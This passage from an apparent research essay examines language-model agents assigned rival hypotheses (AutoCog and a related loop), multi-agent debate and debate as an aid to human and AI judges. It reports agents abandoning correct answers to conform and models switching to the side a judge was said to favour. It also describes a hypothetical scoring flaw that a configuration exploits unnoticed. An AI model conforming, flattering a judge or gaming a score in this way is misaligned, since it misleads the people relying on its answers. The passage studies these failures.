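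The discussions did show where the groups disagreed. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. The groups were far apart on extinction this century but had fairly similar views about the long run, which their forecasts for 2100 would not have revealed.

### What a rival notices and what a rival misses

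Suppose Reinhart and Rogoff had designed their study of debt and growth with an economist who expected the opposite result. The two sides would have had to agree beforehand on which years to include and how to weight the countries, and they would probably have argued about both. Those choices caused most of the distortion in the published result. A rival would also have made our agent name its configuration before the test instead of choosing the best of 20 afterwards.

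But a rival economist would have had no reason to object to the spreadsheet's row range in advance, because nobody planned to leave out five countries. Slips like this happen after the rivals have agreed on the method. If a neutral analyst makes one, both sides get the same wrong number. The side it hurts may look for the mistake, as Tononi's side did when it examined the choice of electrodes. If the slip hurts neither side, or both are content with the result, it could easily go unnoticed. An error hunter with the code and data could find it much more cheaply than a second team of rivals.

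## Language-model agents assigned rival hypotheses

An adversarial collaboration between people needs opponents who are willing to work together, sometimes for years. Opponents are much easier to arrange with language models, because one model can argue for a theory in one session and for its rival in another. Two systems published in 2026 use models this way to automate the whole procedure, from choosing an experiment to revising the theory that did worse.

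### A loop of experiments and revisions

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, give each agent a theory and at least one program that implements it. A tool called GeCCo writes these programs with a language model, although researchers can supply their own. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It compares the programs' predictions and summarises where they diverge.
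2. Each agent proposes experiments that should separate its theory from the others.
3. The system discards badly formed proposals and runs the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. It records what each theory predicts, collects the data and updates the probability of each theory.
5. The agents interpret the result, criticise the other theories, and may revise their own theory's parameters and secondary assumptions.

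Expected information gain measures how much a result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For two equally probable theories and a yes-or-no response, it is

$$H\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the theories give to "yes". If these are 90% and 10%, a single response is worth 0.53 bits. If both are 90%, it is worth nothing.

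Chandramouli and colleagues tested the loop with three theories of how people learn categories. In the generalized context model (GCM), people compare a new object with examples they remember. In RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar objects into clusters and start a new cluster when the old ones fail. The researchers generated data from one theory at a time, replaced up to 40% of the responses with random ones, and counted how often the system identified the right theory.

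| True theory | No random responses | With random responses |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | Always recovered | Always recovered |
| SUSTAIN | Always recovered | Highly recoverable except at the highest level, 40% |
| RULEX | Always recovered | Not recovered above 10% |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If 40% of responses are random, predictions of 90% and 10% become 74% and 26%, and the information from each response falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. The system would need about three times as many responses to learn the same amount.

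In the RULEX case, the system came to favour a wrong theory when it should have stayed undecided, which is worse than a shortage of information. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is biased towards programs in the style of the other two theories. If so, a true theory can lose because a language model implemented it badly. In the Cogitate study, the theorists themselves agreed to the predictions. A RULEX theorist could play a similar role here by writing the program.

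All of these data came from a model already among the candidates. This lets researchers check the answer, but real people may not follow any of the three theories.

### Two advocates and an arbiter

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, describe AutoCog, a related system that has collected data from people. (Chandramouli and Kachergis worked on it too.) Participants see how several experts of known accuracy rate two products, and choose the better product. There are three established theories of how people do this:

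- **Take-the-best:** they follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently.
- **Tallying:** they count how many experts favour each product.
- **Weighted additive:** they add up the ratings and give more weight to accurate experts.

Each AutoCog run starts with two theories, each with an advocate. The advocate designs an experiment whose results should favor its own theory, and chooses a statistic that should differ between the two theories. Before recruiting participants, AutoCog simulates both theories and accepts the design only if 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart at the 1% significance level. If three designs fail this test, AutoCog uses the last one anyway.

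AutoCog runs both advocates' experiments. An arbiter agent then compares the two theories with all the data collected so far and decides which to revise or replace. AutoCog generates several candidates for the new version, simulates them on the earlier experiments and keeps the one that fits best.

In the first tests, simulated participants followed one of three established theories, and AutoCog started from the other two. Its final theories predicted the participants' choices with a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.066 for the starting theories. The closer of the two final theories had an error of 0.0025, which Jagadish and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from a perfect match. But nobody can pick the closer theory without knowing the right answer, so 0.013 is the fairer figure. That error rose to 0.029 when three-quarters of the responses AutoCog learned from were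 random.

A language model has been trained on text about the established theories, so it might propose them whatever the data show. Jagadish and colleagues therefore also simulated six odd strategies, such as repeating the previous choice or consulting the least accurate expert first. AutoCog recovered four of them within five cycles. For the other two, it took up to 20 cycles to find theories that behaved similarly. This is good evidence that the model can propose theories based on the data instead of repeating established ones, at least when the data contain no noise.

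### Theories from human choices

AutoCog then ran twice with 250 human participants each time, who earned $0.80 each, or about $200 per run. In the first run, experts gave only ratings of 0 or 1. In the best theory to emerge, people distort the experts' stated accuracies before using them as weights. Its error in predicting the results of an older study, which AutoCog had not used, was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best established theory. Two earlier projects involving some of the same researchers had reached a similar model by different methods.

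The second run allowed a range of ratings and produced a theory of diminishing returns, in which an increase from 0 to 1 counts for more than an increase from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered three predictions and tested them on new participants. The new theory matched people's choices more often than any of the three established theories did. When one product had an advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had an equal advantage at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time. The third prediction, that a preference weakens if all the ratings move up the scale, received weak support. The difference was 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 6.1).

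This is impressive for a system that designed its own experiments, but the researchers did not test one rival theory fairly. The second run had ended in a tie between diminishing returns and a threshold theory, which holds that people treat a rating as satisfactory if it reaches some threshold and ignore how far above or below it is. Both theories had an average error of 0.018. The researchers, not the agents, picked diminishing returns, because the threshold theory made too many predictions close to 50%. They then tested diminishing returns against the three established theories but left out the threshold theory.

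The 58% result does not rule out the threshold theory either. Suppose one product has ratings of 1 and 4, the other has 0 and 5, and someone's threshold is 1. The first product has two satisfactory ratings and the second has one, so this person will choose the first. A threshold of 5 gives the opposite choice, and thresholds in between give no preference. If low thresholds are more common than high ones, both theories predict the observed result. An advocate for the threshold theory would have had every reason to point this out, but the advocates had no part in the follow-up study. (The paper also contradicts itself about which two theories each human run started from, a slip that neither advocate would have had a reason to look for.)

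Trials outside cognitive science seem to be rare. The closest is the demonstration by Fa and Culjak, who gave two agents opposite instructions about vitamin D and depression. The agents wrote separate analyses of old data and never had to agree on a test. Fa and Culjak expect that agents with access to automated laboratories will eventually design and run the deciding experiments. Psychology is an easier place to start because AutoCog can recruit people online for an experiment that takes about eight minutes.

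### Assignment in place of conviction

A human rival usually believes in the theory, knows it well and would be embarrassed if it failed, whereas an agent argues for it because it was told to. In some ways this is an advantage. Kahneman noticed that the losing side always finds an explanation for an unwelcome result. Agents can do this too, but in AutoCog the explanation has to be written as a program, which AutoCog tests on the earlier experiments and then on new ones. The agent also has no reputation to protect if the arbiter replaces its theory.

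An agent can argue either side of a question, but how well it argues can depend on which side it is assigned. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models took on 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, then had the models argue both sides. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when the assigned side matched their earlier answer. But when a different AI compared individual arguments without knowing the models' earlier answers, it rated the arguments against those answers as clearer and more relevant.

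These findings are hard to reconcile, and neither shows which arguments were sounder, because the questions had no agreed answers. They are still a good reason to run each dispute twice with the sides swapped. Carro and colleagues also found that models allowed to choose a side often switched to the one they had been told the judge would favour, which assigning the sides prevents.

A rival's motive to keep searching is harder to replace. AutoCog accepts the first design that passes its 1% test, even if a little more thought would produce one far more likely to refute the opposing theory. A human who wanted that theory to fail might keep searching.

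*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that instructing debating agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not reduce how often they abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. Describing a payoff in a prompt therefore seems to be a poor substitute for giving agents something to lose.

Both advocates may also share a mistaken idea of what the theories say. A single Gemini model played every role in AutoCog's experiments, including the arbiter. AutoCog checks that a program runs and fits the data, but not that it matches the theory written beside it. Two human theorists would probably notice a misstatement of their own theories, but two sessions of one model could easily accept the same misstatement.

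### Agents that agree too soon

Experiments on multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's, show how easily agents give in. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked at cases where agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. They counted how often the agents failed to finish in agreement on the right answer. On a set of common-sense questions:

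| Debaters | Failures without a judge | Failures with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 41% |
| Two copies of Qwen3 32B | 82% | 41% |
| One of each | 80% | 36% |

Some of the failures without a judge were debates that ended in disagreement, but in many, an agent dropped a correct answer. The agents that did this most often also tended to copy others without giving reasons, as rated by another model (a correlation of 0.90). Tossing a coin between the two original answers would fail 50% of the time, so the judge's results are less impressive than they first appear.

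Using two different models barely helped. Yao and colleagues also told agents how agreeable to be, on an eight-level scale. Pairs of very agreeable agents generally did worst, but the best and worst combinations never differed by more than about six points in accuracy. These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and Qwen's extended reasoning was switched off, so newer models may be better at holding their positions.

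Conformity isn't the only reason such debates fail. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own answer alone than when they debate without guidance. It distinguishes conformity from two other problems: the extra text alone can worsen an agent's reasoning, and the rule for combining answers can fail.

Assigning sides protects against some of this, because it can keep a disagreement going until the data arrive. The debaters in these experiments were free to change their answers, while an AutoCog advocate has to propose a test for its own theory in every cycle, even if it would otherwise have agreed with its opponent. The arbiter has no assigned side, so it could still adopt whichever interpretation sounds more confident.

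### Whether arguments help a judge

Even agents that firmly defend opposing hypotheses are useful only if their arguments help whoever has to decide. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, one true and one false. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Before reading a debate, 41% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 58% did. Hearing from a single advocate produced no improvement.

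So two copies of one model can produce arguments that help people when each is assigned a side. But 58% accuracy is too low to base a scientific conclusion on, since guessing would give 50%. Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

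In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with its answer instead of being assigned a side. Debate helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the model that solved the problem, and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

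The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single independent critique. This explanation needs more testing because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests that an arbiter of research should spend its effort running checks rather than reading replies.

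### A dispute about the 20 configurations

Suppose two agents running on the same model are assigned opposing views of the configuration that our research agent chose from 20. One argues that its gain of 1.9 points is real, and the other that it is noise. Rerunning the program with the same seed and test data would not help decide between them, because both expect 1.9 again. New seeds on the old test data could mislead them, because even a useless configuration kept an average gain of about 0.93 in the earlier example, about halfway between the 0 and the 1.9 that the two agents might predict.

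Fresh test data settle it. The first agent predicts an average gain of 1.9 and the second predicts 0. If $n$ reruns on fresh data give an average of $m$, the result favours a real gain over noise by a factor of

$$e^{\,1.9\,n\,(m-0.95)}.$$

An average of 0.1 across three reruns would favour the noise hypothesis by about 127 to 1. Whichever agent is right, three reruns have a 5% chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis.

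The losing agent could reply that the gain is real but only half a point. That is a new prediction, and distinguishing a half-point gain from zero with the same reliability takes 44 reruns. Such a reply might prolong an argument between people for years. But the agent has to commit to a number, and the operator can decide whether testing for a gain that small is worth the reruns.

If the scoring program in this example instead marked unfinished answers as correct, and the winning configuration made the model leave more answers unfinished, the gain would appear on fresh data every time. The agent that called the gain real would win and its opponent would concede, even though the model had not improved, because both agents assumed that a higher score means better answers.

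Different models might share this assumption too, because the dispute was about whether the gain was noise, and a faulty scoring program is not noise. The loop would not correct them. If both sides are certain that the scoring is right, checking the scored answers by hand has an expected information gain of zero, so the system will always choose another experiment. Choosing tests on which the theories disagree makes the loop efficient, but it also directs the loop away from testing what the theories share.

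The second agent would have more reason to inspect the scoring program if its assignment were broadened to arguing, on any grounds, that the configuration does not improve the model. It might still miss the fault if the language model it runs on tends to misread that kind of code. An error hunter with no side in the dispute could be told to list the things both predictions depend on and check them first.

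### The missing control

None of this shows that two rivals are better than one agent told to consider both views. AutoCog's developers made the closest comparison. In some runs, they replaced the advocates' instructions with neutral ones that presented both theories and told the agent it had no stake in either. The resulting experiments separated the theories about as well as the advocates' did.

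The final theories were also equally good for two of the three simulated strategies. For the third, repeating the previous choice, AutoCog succeeded in all three runs with advocates and in none of the three with neutral instructions. If the instructions made no difference and three of the six runs would have succeeded regardless, a split at least this uneven would still occur 10% of the time. The test used simulated data and changed only how the agents designed experiments, so it did not show the effect of replacing two agents with one.

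Designing experiments deliberately seemed to matter, since AutoCog never recovered two of the three strategies when experiments were generated randomly. But a neutral agent can also design experiments deliberately, so this isn't evidence that having rivals helps.

A fair comparison requires equal computing because two agents that argue for several rounds generate far more text than one agent that answers once. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both arrangements the same number of thinking tokens (the units of text in which a model reasons) for questions that require several steps, and the single agent did as well or better. *PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. Debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, but neither arrangement had enough tokens to finish reasoning. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5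 points.

Other results suggest that the choice of models also matters. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites work in which revising answers did less damage in panels of different models than in panels of copies of one model. But all these tests involved answering questions. None of the agents had to design an experiment or revise a theory after seeing new data, the tasks for which a rival is supposed to be useful.

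A proper control would compare at least three arrangements on the same disputes:

| Arrangement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Two agents, each assigned one theory | The method itself |
| Two agents, both told to consider both theories | Whether the assigned sides help |
| One agent told to consider both theories | Whether a second agent helps |

Each arrangement should use the same model and the same total number of tokens, experiments and participants. The researchers should measure how often each arrangement ends with the right theory. They should include disputes in which both theories are false, and some in which the theories share a planted mistake like the faulty scoring program. Otherwise an arrangement could score well by choosing correctly between two theories, even if it can't recognize when both are false.

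Three runs per arrangement are far too few. Each arrangement would need about 80 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% of disputes resolved correctly. With simulated participants, the only expense would be computing. If one agent did as well as two rivals, researchers could use one and spend the money saved on more experiments.
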